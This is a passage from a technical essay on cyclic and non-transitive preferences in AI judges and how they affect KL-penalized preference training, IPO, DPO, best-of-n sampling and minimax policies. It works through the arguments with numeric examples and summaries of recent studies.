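| UltraFeedback | A over B and B over C, but not A over C | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 7.6% |
| | | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10.8% |
| AlpacaEval | non-transitive judgments of three models' outputs | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
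| | | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |

The rows are hard to compare because the studies don't fully define their percentages. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, because otherwise the third choice cannot create a cycle. They do not say whether their percentages refer to all triples or only the testable ones. A coin-tossing judge would produce cycles in 25% of all triples but 50% of the testable ones. Tripathi and colleagues report a percentage of "samples" without defining a sample. If a sample is a prompt with four responses, the coin-toss figure is the 62.5% given above. Their judges could also declare a tie, and under their definition a tie between A and C may count as a violation.

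Stronger judges made fewer violations in the two studies that compared models of clearly different strength. Tripathi and colleagues found fewer for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion one, and Xu and colleagues found far fewer for GPT-4-Turbo than for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was barely more consistent than random choice. GPT-4-Turbo's violation rate was highest on the trio of models that were about equally good. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not detect differences in quality between the outputs and relied on its biases instead. None of the three studies tested a judge from 2026, so today's strongest models may well have lower rates.

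Cycles can also come from how an evaluator turns the judge's scores into preferences. Many evaluators ask a language model to score each response separately, say from 1 to 9, and the model assigns a probability to each possible score. Ranking responses by their average score can never produce a cycle. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, also test a rule that draws one score for each response and prefers the response more likely to get the higher draw. They note that this rule can be intransitive. Suppose the first response is equally likely to get 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but the first outscores the second, the second outscores the third, and the third outscores the first, each with probability 5/9.

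### Real cycles or noise

All the rates in the table are below 25%, and this makes them hard to interpret. Suppose that strong stochastic transitivity holds and the judge answers each pair once, independently. Let p be the chance of choosing the best of the three responses over the middle one, q the chance of choosing the middle one over the worst, and r the chance of choosing the best over the worst. The chance of a cycle is

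p q (1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q) r.

This falls as r rises, and r is at least as large as both p and q. If p is larger, setting r equal to p gives p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, and the same argument works if q is larger. Random errors around a single scale of quality can therefore produce any rate up to 25%, so a measured rate of 5% or 15% does not rule out that explanation.

How often cycles appear depends as much on the sampling procedure as on the preferences. In the running example, an annotator who judges all three pairs never produces a cycle. If a different random annotator judges each pair, a cycle appears with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or 33%. If a large panel votes on each pair, the majority's choices form a cycle every time. For X, Y and Z, the majority's preferences have no cycle, but using a different annotator for each pair still produces one 26.5% of the time, more than the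 25% expected from coin tosses.

Chawla and colleagues therefore tested strong stochastic transitivity directly, which also bears more closely on whether the reference matters. They gave seven open-weight language models 50 items on each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and, in ethical dilemmas from the Moral Machine study, the person a runaway car should hit. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. For each triple of items, the researchers computed how far the best item's win rate over the worst fell below what the condition requires. They then compared the average shortfall with that in data simulated from the single scale that best fit the model's choices.

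The shortfall was larger than in the simulations for nearly every combination of model and task. It stayed larger when the test was limited to a single prompt and a single order of presentation, so differences in wording and order do not explain it. The excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

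Their explanation is that a model holds several consistent orderings and draws on a different one each time it answers, like the three groups of annotators in the running example. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, with some chance of a random answer, and tested it on pairs left out of the fit. In most cases the mixture predicted these pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and on half-lives. On factual tasks the extra orderings look more like confusion than competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples.

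The evidence against a single noisy ordering seems stronger than the evidence for several consistent ones. Chawla and colleagues say that their method cannot separate several orderings from noise that is correlated across items, and that nobody has independently checked the inferred orderings. For Gemma 4 31B, the fit found a single ordering on three of the four tasks, yet the test rejected a single ordering on those tasks too. Something other than a mixture of orderings must explain those rejections.

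Xu and colleagues found that position bias, the effect of the order in which a judge sees the responses, contributes substantially to non-transitivity but is not its only cause. Showing the stronger judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced their measure of non-transitivity by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing one order at random.

A developer needs to know whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. Errors that change from one query to the next average out over many comparisons and leave no cycle in the preference matrix. But an error that is the same every time, like the misplaced Denver, becomes part of the matrix, and training then rewards a model for exploiting it, whether or not the judge's choice reflects coherent values.

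### Human preferences

There is much less evidence about people. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human comparisons but report cycle rates only for the language models. Those models agreed with the human choice in fewer than 70% of cases, so their cycles are weak evidence of whether human annotators would produce any.

Annotators often disagree. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for which several people judged the same pairs of responses, Wang, Zhang and Choi count 1,132 unanimous comparisons out of 1,814. Disagreement makes a cycle possible but does not make one likely, because only some combinations of differing rankings produce a cycle.

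The human votes in the Moral Machine data are the most detailed evidence available here. The mixture model of Chawla and colleagues split them into three orderings. One, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, spares doctors, executives and others of high status, and a third has the remaining 15%. If each ordering were a fixed ranking, the favourite of the 59% group would be a Condorcet winner. The opponent could still matter, as it does with X, Y and Z, which also have a Condorcet winner that half of the annotators place first. Moral dilemmas about strangers are an unusual subject, so these weights are a poor basis for estimating a rate for chatbot responses.

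People can also contradict themselves without having cyclic preferences, as in the study of frontal-lobe damage mentioned earlier.

### From a cycle rate to a loss

Even a perfectly measured cycle rate would not say how much a developer loses by training against a fixed opponent. The examples in this section make the point:

| Preferences | Triples that form a cycle | Condorcet winner | Highest win rate against a best response, for the worst reference |
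|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 of 1 | none | 66.7% |
| X, Y and Z | 0 of 1 | X | 60% |
| A, B, C and D, where D wins 70% | 1 of 4 | D | 50% |
| A, B, C and D, where D wins 60% | 1 of 4 | D | 66.7% |

The developer can lose 10 points in the second row, which has no cycles, but loses nothing in the third, where a quarter of the triples are cycles. A quarter is the share we would expect if a coin flip decided each preference.

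The margins matter too. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A with probability 51% instead of 66.7%, a cycle counter would count the same cycle, but the best response's win rate against its strongest opponent would be only one point below 50%. Xu and colleagues raise the same objection to their own cycle rate. If a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, the rate treats a 49% chance of A beating C the same as a 0% chance. They added a second measure, which compares each observed win rate with the one that Bradley-Terry predicts from the other two. This measure differed between two trios of models that both had a cycle rate of 3.98%.

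It also matters where in the ranking the cycles occur. Xu and colleagues cite work by Czarnecki and colleagues on real-world games, in which cycles were most common among players of medium strength and rarer towards the top. If preferences over text followed the same pattern, most cycles would be harmless. But GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate of cycles came from three models of about equal strength, and a developer who has already discarded the bad responses is also choosing among responses of about equal strength.

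Xu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to judge 20 models against each other and averaged the win rates over all instructions. No three models formed a cycle in these averages, yet the ranking still depended on which model served as the baseline, as it does for X, Y and Z. Cycles on single instructions can cancel out in the averages if they run in different directions. Replacing the fixed baseline with a tournament in which every model played every other changed the ranking modestly, raising its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

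Cycles on single prompts matter more for training than for leaderboards, because a best response can choose a different answer for each prompt, while a leaderboard cannot choose a different model for each prompt. GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate, 8.45%, gives a rough sense of scale. If one of three candidates always beat the trained model's answer on 8.45% of instructions, and the best candidate won half the time on the rest, an opponent that always picked the best candidate would have a win rate of 54.2%. If the preferences on those 8.45% were the 2/3 cycle instead, its win rate would be 51.4%. Both estimates could be too low, because they ignore instructions like X, Y and Z and because an opponent has many more than three responses to choose from.

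## What training with a KL penalty produces

Against a fixed reference, the best response to a prompt is a single answer that the model gives every time. Training rarely goes that far, because developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference. They maximize

W(π, μ) − τ KL(π‖μ), where KL(π‖μ) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that μ rarely gives. In the running example, a policy that always answers C has a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30 from the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The penalty is the divergence multiplied by the penalty strength τ. At τ = 0.1, always answering C raises the win rate by 5 points but incurs a penalty of 23 points, so the developer would do better to leave the model unchanged.

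### The closed form

One policy maximizes this objective:

π\*(y) = μ(y) exp(W(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y μ(y) exp(W(y)/τ) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To check this, solve the formula for W(y), which gives W(y) = τ log(π\*(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z, and put the result into the objective. The logarithms of μ cancel, and what remains is

W(π, μ) − τ KL(π‖μ) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π\*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies coincide, so the maximum is at π = π\*. Zhang and Ranganath derive the formula in the same way and treat training as moving the model towards the target π\*.

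For any two responses the formula gives

π\*(y)/π\*(z) = μ(y)/μ(z) × exp((W(y) − W(z))/τ).

Training multiplies the reference's odds between two responses by a factor that depends on the difference in their win rates. A response that has zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability. Since W(y) lies between 0 and 1, the odds can change by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

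### The running example

With μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the win rates against the reference were 53.3% for A, 41.7% for B and 55.0% for C. The formula then gives these policies:

| τ | A | B | C | KL divergence | Win rate against μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 27.6% | 10.5% | 0.001 | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 73.9% | 11.5% | 14.6% | 0.10 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 53.1% | 0.0% | 46.9% | 0.66 | 54.1% |
| near 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 | 55.0% |

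As the penalty weakens, A first gains probability from B, which has by far the lowest win rate, and then loses it to C, which has the highest. C's win rate is only 1.7 points above A's, and C starts with a sixth of A's probability, so it overtakes A only when τ falls below about 0.009 and reaches 99% probability only at about 0.0026.

All but the last of these policies are mixed, as a minimax policy would be in this cycle, but they are mixed because the formula multiplies the reference's probabilities, which are themselves mixed. The formula does not balance A against C, the response that beats it. At τ = 0.1 the policy answers A more often than the reference did, and always answering C beats it 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the reference. As τ goes to zero, the mixture disappears. Pásztor and colleagues note that the minimax policy, by contrast, has to stay mixed even at τ = 0 when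 no response has a majority against all the others.

The penalty smooths out the jump near balance when τ is large compared with the differences in W(y). Against the reference (0.343, 0.323, 0.333), the unpenalized best response is to answer C every time, for a gain of 0.3 points. At τ = 0.1, C only rises from 33.3% to 34.5%. At τ = 0.001, the jump is back, with C at almost 99%.

### One reference with two jobs

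In the closed form, μ appears twice, as the opponent that determines W(y) and as the anchor, the policy from which the penalty measures distance. (Zhang and Ranganath use "anchor" for the opponent.) The opponent and the anchor can be different policies. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write the formula for this case, where π\*(y) is proportional to the anchor's probability of y times exp(W(y)/τ), with W(y) computed against the opponent. If the opponent is the trained policy itself, the same equation describes the penalized minimax policy.

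Separating the jobs shows how much each contributes. At τ = 0.1 in the running example:

| Opponent | Anchor | Trained policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.739, 0.115, 0.146) |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | balanced | (0.401, 0.125, 0.474) |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.834, 0.130, 0.037) |
| balanced | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) |

With a balanced anchor, C becomes the most common answer even though the opponent has not changed. If the opponent is balanced, each of the three responses wins half the time, so training returns the anchor unchanged at any τ.

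### Identity Preference Optimization

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of objectives that includes this one. Each objective applies a non-decreasing function to each win probability, averages the results against a fixed opponent, and subtracts the KL penalty. If the function leaves the probability unchanged, the objective is the penalized win rate, and the method is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Azar and colleagues were motivated partly by the fact that RLHF replaces preferences between pairs with scores for single responses, which they regard as one of its two main approximations.

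IPO does not need to sample from the model during training. It learns from stored comparisons, each with a winner and a loser, and minimizes the average of

( log[π(winner)/anchor(winner)] − log[π(loser)/anchor(loser)] − 1/(2τ) )².

It is not obvious that this has anything to do with win rates. To see the connection, write θ(y) for τ log(π(y)/anchor(y)), which measures how far training has raised or lowered y. Each comparison pulls θ(winner) − θ(loser) towards 1/2. For a given pair y and z, the pull is towards +1/2 whenever y wins and −1/2 whenever z wins, and a squared loss settles at the average, which is P(y beats z) − 1/2. With many pairs at once, setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

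θ(y) − (average of θ over μ) = W(y) − 1/2,

where μ is the policy that wrote the compared responses. So θ(y) equals W(y) plus a constant, which is the closed form again. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove the equivalence for any preference matrix and any pair of opponent and anchor.

In a cycle, the pairwise comparisons conflict. In the running example, they would set θ(A) − θ(B), θ(B) − θ(C) and θ(C) − θ(A) to 1/6 each, but these differences must add up to zero. The compromise is 0.117, −0.133 and 0.017. θ(B) − θ(C) has the wrong sign, as it did in the Bradley-Terry fit.

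*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the training pairs as draws from μ, so the opponent is whichever model or models wrote the responses in the dataset. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) instead defines IPO's reward as the chance of beating a draw from the anchor, which is the case where the anchor is also the opponent. A developer who trains on a public dataset of other models' responses is in the more general case, and may never have thought of those models as the opponent.

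Chen and colleagues analyze how the choice of opponent affects IPO's ranking when the anchor is balanced. For any fixed opponent, there are preferences under which IPO does not rank the Condorcet winner first, as with X, Y and Z, where Y ranked first against most references. They also show that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, IPO ranks it first against some opponent. This is of limited practical help, since finding such an opponent requires knowing something about the preference matrix, and they leave open how to find one. Under strong stochastic transitivity, every opponent gives the same order.

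Chen and colleagues also study repeated training, in which each new model becomes the next opponent. In the running example, with a balanced anchor that never changes and the latest model as the only opponent, their instability condition implies that the policy keeps circling if τ is below about 0.096. If half of the opponent's responses come from a fixed balanced source instead, the threshold drops to 0.048. If the latest model also becomes the anchor, no value of τ prevents the circling. In simulations with 118 cyclic matrices derived from HelpSteer ratings, a weaker penalty and a more frequently updated anchor both made the oscillations larger. The cycles were possible because they judged each pair of responses on a randomly chosen attribute, so the simulations are evidence about the training dynamics, not about how often cycles occur.

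### Reward maximization on a log-odds scale

RLHF with a KL penalty fits the same scheme, with log-odds of winning in place of win probabilities. Under Bradley-Terry, a policy's average log-odds against any fixed opponent equal its average reward minus a constant, so maximizing the reward also maximizes the log-odds. The solution is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ), where μ is only the reference policy for the KL penalty.

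If preferences are cyclic, the opponent still affects the policy through the fitted scores. In the running example, the scores are about 0 for B, 0.48 for A and 0.54 for C. At τ = 0.1, they produce a policy that answers A about 75% of the time, C about 25% and B almost never, with a win rate of 53.7%. Maximizing the penalized win rate at the same τ gave 52.2%. The difference is mostly one of scale, since log-odds vary more than probabilities. In this example, averaging the log-odds directly gives exactly the same policies as averaging probabilities if τ is about 4.2 times as large for the log-odds. Values of τ are therefore not comparable between the two kinds of objective.

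Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has the same objective as RLHF but learns from stored comparisons, like IPO. Zhang and Ranganath point out that the losses these methods use have the right minimum, but before training reaches it, a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate. In one example they constructed, a model with a DPO loss of 0.51 wins 54% of the time against the starting model, while another with a worse loss of 0.78 wins 67%. A developer who chooses among partly trained models by their loss can therefore pick one with a lower win rate.

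### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also raise the win rate without training. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compares best-of-n sampling with the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

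Gui and colleagues assume that every response has a reward, that the higher reward always wins, and that there are no ties. The best of n draws from the reference then beats one further draw with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. This gives a win rate of 66.7% for n = 2 and 88.9% for n = 8. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference is log n − (n − 1)/n. Under the same assumptions, the policy with the highest win rate for a given divergence is the closed form above, with W(y) equal to the share of the reference's responses that y outscores. At the divergence of best-of-2, its win rate is about 67.6%, less than one percentage point above that of best-of-2. Gui and colleagues find that this gap shrinks as n grows.

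Real models choose from a finite set of responses, so the divergence formula gives an upper bound for them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) credits two recent papers with proving this, after several others had treated the formula as exact. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n gives no response more than n times its reference probability, and therefore that the pairwise errors of an imperfect reward model grow by a factor of at most n.

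Assuming a single reward rules out cycles, and win rates are very different without that assumption. In the running example, the fitted reward model ranks C first, A second and B last. Best-of-2 with this model answers A 72% of the time, C 19% and B 9%, and wins 52.6% against the reference. Best-of-8 wins 54.3%, compared with 88.9% under a single reward, because no policy can exceed 55% here. Best-of-2 still trades off win rate against divergence well, since the penalized policy with the same divergence also wins 52.6%.

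A developer might prefer to pick the best response by majority votes between pairs, without a reward model. This can fail when preferences are cyclic, because a set that contains A, B and C has no winner. If each set is eight draws from the reference, 53% of sets contain all three.

To avoid generating n drafts for every answer, developers also fine-tune a model to imitate best-of-n. The simplest version trains on the preferred response of each pair. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if both responses come from the starting model, the trained model's win rate is 50% plus twice the variance of W(y) over the starting model's responses. In the running example the variance is 0.003, so the win rate is 50.6%.

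Gui and colleagues' own version, BoNBoN, combines ordinary fine-tuning on the best of n responses with an IPO-style loss on the best and the worst. The value of n fixes the penalty strength, at about 0.028 for n = 8, so the strength needs no tuning. They tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It reached higher win rates than DPO and IPO for the same change in response length, and versions of DPO and IPO with similar win rates nearly doubled the length. Estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes in length well, which is a reason to doubt that the penalty protects the properties a developer wants to keep. An existing reward model was used both to label the training data and to evaluate the results, so the experiment contained no cycles, and a method that exploited the reward model's quirks would have scored well.

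### What training reaches in practice

Zhang and Ranganath tested whether training finds the optimal policy described above. They used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and two public datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). For each dataset, they fine-tuned a starting model on the responses and trained a judge on the human comparisons. They treated the judge's preferences as the ground truth, using the judge both to relabel the comparisons and to measure final win rates against the starting model.

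The experiments compared three objectives, which averaged the win probabilities, their logarithms or their log-odds. The probabilities came from the judge itself, an imperfect second judge or a Bradley-Terry reward model, and the KL penalty strength was 1, 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. These choices give 36 combinations for each dataset. All runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

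The win rates ranged from 33.8% to 70.5%, and 19 of the 72 runs ended below 50%, worse than the model they started from. When the objective is the plain win rate, the theoretical optimum cannot be below 50%, because an unchanged model wins 50% and incurs no penalty. One run with this objective still ended at 45.1%, even though the same judge supplied its probabilities and measured the result.

In theory, a weaker penalty also always gives a higher win rate. On OpenAssistant, with the plain win rate and the judge's own probabilities, the win rate rose from 52.3% at τ = 1 to 66.2% at 0.1 and 66.7% at 0.01, then fell to 52.1% at 0.001. For RLHF, the trained models fell well short of the win rates that Zhang and Ranganath computed for the target policies on this dataset. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge made the results worse, so errors in the reward model do not explain the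 shortfall.

Training loss, which measures how well the optimization succeeded, predicted the final win rate much better than any design choice did. The rank correlation between training loss and win rate had a p-value of about 0.00008. The p-values were 0.13 for the penalty strength, 0.97 for the source of the probabilities, and 0.54 to 0.87 for comparisons between the three objectives.

The evidence that optimization matters looks solid, but the evidence that the objective does not matter is weaker. On HH, runs that averaged plain probabilities won 62% on average, and runs that averaged logarithms won 46%. On OpenAssistant the order was reversed, at 57% and 60%, so pooling the two datasets hides the difference. Each win rate comes from only 100 prompts. The study also covers only one small model and one training algorithm, so larger models with better-tuned training may come closer to their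 targets.

Noise in the estimates of W(y) is likely to be a general difficulty. During training, Zhang and Ranganath estimated W(y) by comparing y with a single response drawn from the starting model. In the running example, the standard deviation of this estimate is 10 points for A and 15 for C, while W(A) and W(C) differ by 1.7 points. RLHF avoids some of this noise by leaving out the opponent's reward, which is only a constant. Leaving it out raised the win rate from 51.8% to 70.5% on HH at τ = 0.001, but on OpenAssistant at τ = 0.1 the version that kept it did better, at 73.1% against 66.7%.

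Cycles make small optimization errors more consequential. In the running example at τ = 0.01, the optimal policy splits its answers between A and C and scores 0.535 on the penalized objective, while always answering A scores 0.528 and always answering C scores 0.527. A training run that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could end at any of the three, and the opponent that beats "always A" two times in three is different from the one that beats "always C". A developer therefore can't use the formula to identify which opponent to worry about and has to test the trained model.

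## Minimax policies and the price of their guarantee

A developer who cannot say which opponents a model will meet can judge each policy by its worst result. For any policy π, some opponent does best against it, and π's win rate against that opponent is the lowest π can get. A minimax policy is one whose lowest win rate is as high as possible:

π\* maximizes min_ν W(π, ν).

The reference μ does not appear in this definition. As before, the strongest opponent can always be a single response, so it is enough to check π against each response.

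### Why the guarantee is exactly 50%

Let v be the highest win rate that any policy can guarantee. Then v cannot exceed 50%, because the opponent could play the same policy, and every policy wins exactly half the time against itself.

The other half of the argument uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In a two-player game with finitely many moves, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter:

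max_π min_ν W(π, ν) = min_ν max_π W(π, ν).

The left side is v, and the right side is the lowest win rate to which the second player can hold the first. Both players choose from the same responses under the same matrix, so the second player can also guarantee a win rate of v but no higher, which makes the right side 1 − v. By the theorem, v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2. Every preference matrix therefore has a policy that wins at least 50% of the time against every opponent.

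If both players use a minimax policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The policy's win rate against itself is 50%, which is the average of its win rates against the responses it gives. None of those is below 50%, so each is exactly 50%. A minimax policy can therefore win more than half the time only against responses it never gives.

### Finding the policy

With a known preference matrix, a linear program finds the policy. It chooses the probabilities π(y) and a number v, and maximizes v subject to

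- Σ_y π(y) P(y beats z) ≥ v for every response z,
- Σ_y π(y) = 1, and π(y) ≥ 0 for every response y.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that a computer can solve this in polynomial time. In the running example, the solution is the balanced mixture (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which wins exactly 50% against every opponent. No other policy is minimax, because any imbalance gives one of the three responses a win rate above 50% against it.

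This policy wins 5 percentage points less often against the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) than always answering C does. But no opponent can beat it more than 50% of the time, while an opponent that always answers B beats C 66.7% of the time.

A real prompt has too many possible responses to find the minimax policy with a linear program, so developers approximate it by self-play, in which a model trains against itself rather than a second model. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches a minimax policy, provided the training method's average result approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

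Jumping to the exact best response in every round does not meet that requirement. In the running example, the developer would move through C, B and A in turn, and the average over one full pass would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This average is correct only because the three links of the cycle are equally strong.

### An uneven cycle

Take the three groups of annotators again, but with unequal shares. Let 40% rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. The row response then beats the column response with these probabilities:

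| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| **B** | 35% | 50% | 75% |
| **C** | 60% | 25% | 50% |

A policy that wins exactly half the time against A has to balance its losses from answering B against its gains from answering C. B trails A by 15 points and C leads A by 10, so the policy must give B and C in the ratio 10 to 15. The same reasoning for the other two responses shows that each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Pásztor and colleagues write the result in terms of the group shares:

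- π(A) = 1 − 2α3 = 0.5
- π(B) = 1 − 2α1 = 0.2
- π(C) = 1 − 2α2 = 0.3

The policy's win rates confirm it:

- against A: 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.3 × 60% = 50%
- against B: 0.5 × 65% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 50%
- against C: 0.5 × 40% + 0.2 × 75% + 0.3 × 50% = 50%

The balanced mixture is no longer safe, since B beats it 53.3% of the time.

### When one response beats all the others

If the preferences have a Condorcet winner, the minimax policy always gives that response. It wins more than half the time against every other response and exactly half the time against itself, so no opponent does better than 50%. The minimax policy is unique because any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to the Condorcet winner more than half the time.

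For X, Y and Z, the minimax policy therefore always answers X, whatever the reference is, whereas the best response to most references was Y. In the examples with four responses, it always answers D, including in the one where D wins only 60% of the time. In the example of the five people and three colours, it always answers blue, although red wins the Borda count.

### Several names for one policy

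In 1965 Kreweras described the rule that picks this policy, and Fishburn developed it in 1984. Voting theorists call the resulting probability distribution over candidates a maximal lottery. Dudík and co-authors called it a von Neumann winner in 2015, in work on algorithms that learn only which of two options won a comparison. Wang and colleagues point out that the two names mean the same thing and use "von Neumann winner".

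In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed the policy as a training target for language models and called it a Nash equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues call it a "minimax winner" and tested their method on simulated control tasks.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equilibrium to whole models instead of single responses. For each kind of task, it computes a minimax distribution over the competing models and counts every model with a positive probability as a winner.

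### The case from voting theory

Voting theorists judge a voting rule by the properties it has for every possible population of voters. Several of these properties matter to a developer who combines the preferences of many annotators.

If two groups of annotators have different preference matrices but share a minimax policy, that policy still wins at least 50% of the time against every response after the groups are merged, because each entry of the merged matrix is a weighted average of the two groups' entries. Swamy and colleagues consider this property especially important for developers who reuse old preference data.

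Near-copies also affect the minimax policy less. In the running example, adding one more paraphrase of B to the reference pool changed the best response from C to A. The minimax policy still gives all versions of B a combined probability of one third, however many there are.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues base their case mainly on Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. They cite a result by Brandl and Brandt (2020) that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets a version of these conditions when the rule may choose at random. Wang and colleagues cite a similar uniqueness result from 2016, for a pair of conditions that includes the one about merging groups.

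These results are only as persuasive as their conditions. Kim and colleagues start from different conditions, which the minimax policy does not meet. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of annotators who like it best. In the uneven cycle, 35% of annotators like B best and 25% like C best, but the minimax policy gives B 20% of the time and C 30%.

A policy should also not become less likely to give an answer when annotators start to rank that answer higher, but minimax policies can violate this requirement. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, so the minimax policy gives each answer a third of the time. Then 5% of the annotators, who had ranked C over B over A, move A above B. A now beats B 65% of the time, and always answering A would beat the balanced mixture. To win at least half the time against any opponent again, the policy has to give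 C more often, since C beats A. C's probability rises from 33.3% to 42.9%, and A's falls to 28.6%.

Picking an annotator at random and giving that person's favourite answer would meet all of Kim and colleagues' conditions, but a developer cannot do this from pairwise comparisons alone. If half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A, every comparison is a tie. The same is true if the halves rank B over A over C and C over A over B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the second. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which group shares are compatible with the matrix of comparisons and use those to choose a policy. Their objection is strong for a developer who wants every group to see its favourite answer some of the time, but weaker for one who wants to avoid losing comparisons.

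### A floor of 50%

An untrained model wins 50% against itself, so a 50% win rate can look like no improvement. In the running example, a developer who tracked only the win rate against μ would see no progress from training.

The minimax policy's win rate is higher when the reference contains poor responses. If we add a response E that loses to A, B and C 90% of the time, the minimax policy is still the balanced mixture of A, B and C, and it wins 90% of the time against E. Against a reference that gives E half the time and A, B or C the other half, it wins 70% of the time.

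The guarantee covers only the responses in the matrix. If the developer's matrix left out D, which beats A, B and C 70% of the time, the minimax policy for those three would lose to D 70% of the time. The guarantee is also based only on the judge's preferences, so a policy can be unbeatable according to a poor judge and still give bad answers.

### Facing one known opponent

Some developers do know their opponent. If a company will release a new model only when people prefer it to the current one, the current model is the opponent, and the best response to it is the right choice.

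The choice is harder when the developer expects to face the reference most of the time and a stronger opponent occasionally. In the running example, always answering C does better on average than the minimax policy if more than 77% of comparisons are against the reference and the rest are against an opponent that always answers B.

For X, Y and Z, the minimax policy gives up more win rate. Against the reference (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the minimax policy X has a win rate 26 points lower than Y's. Against an opponent that always answers X, its win rate is only 10 points higher than Y's. X is therefore the better choice only if more than 72% of comparisons are against that opponent rather than the reference.

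There are also policies in between. In the running example, a model that answers A and C equally often and never answers B wins 54.2% of the time against the reference, and no opponent beats it more than 58.3% of the time. Compared with always answering C, this policy lowers the win rate against the reference by less than a percentage point and halves the strongest opponent's advantage.

### The KL penalty brings the reference back

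In practice, developers add the KL penalty to the minimax objective as well. Pásztor and colleagues give the usual form, in which both players pay for moving away from the reference. The first player maximizes and the second minimizes

W(π, ν) − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(ν‖μ).

The game is still symmetric, so its value is again 1/2. Moving the penalty terms to the other side gives the guarantee that remains:

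W(π\*, ν) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π\*‖μ) − τ KL(ν‖μ).

The policy still wins at least half the time against any opponent no further from the reference than it is, but an opponent further away can win more than half the time.

The table below lists the penalized minimax policies for the running example with the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The last two columns give the highest win rate that any unpenalized opponent can reach.

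| τ | Penalized minimax policy (A, B, C) | Against this policy | Against the penalized best response to μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.3%, 17.4%, 22.3% | 57% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 35.8%, 29.8%, 34.4% | 51% | 59% |
| near 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 50% | 67% |

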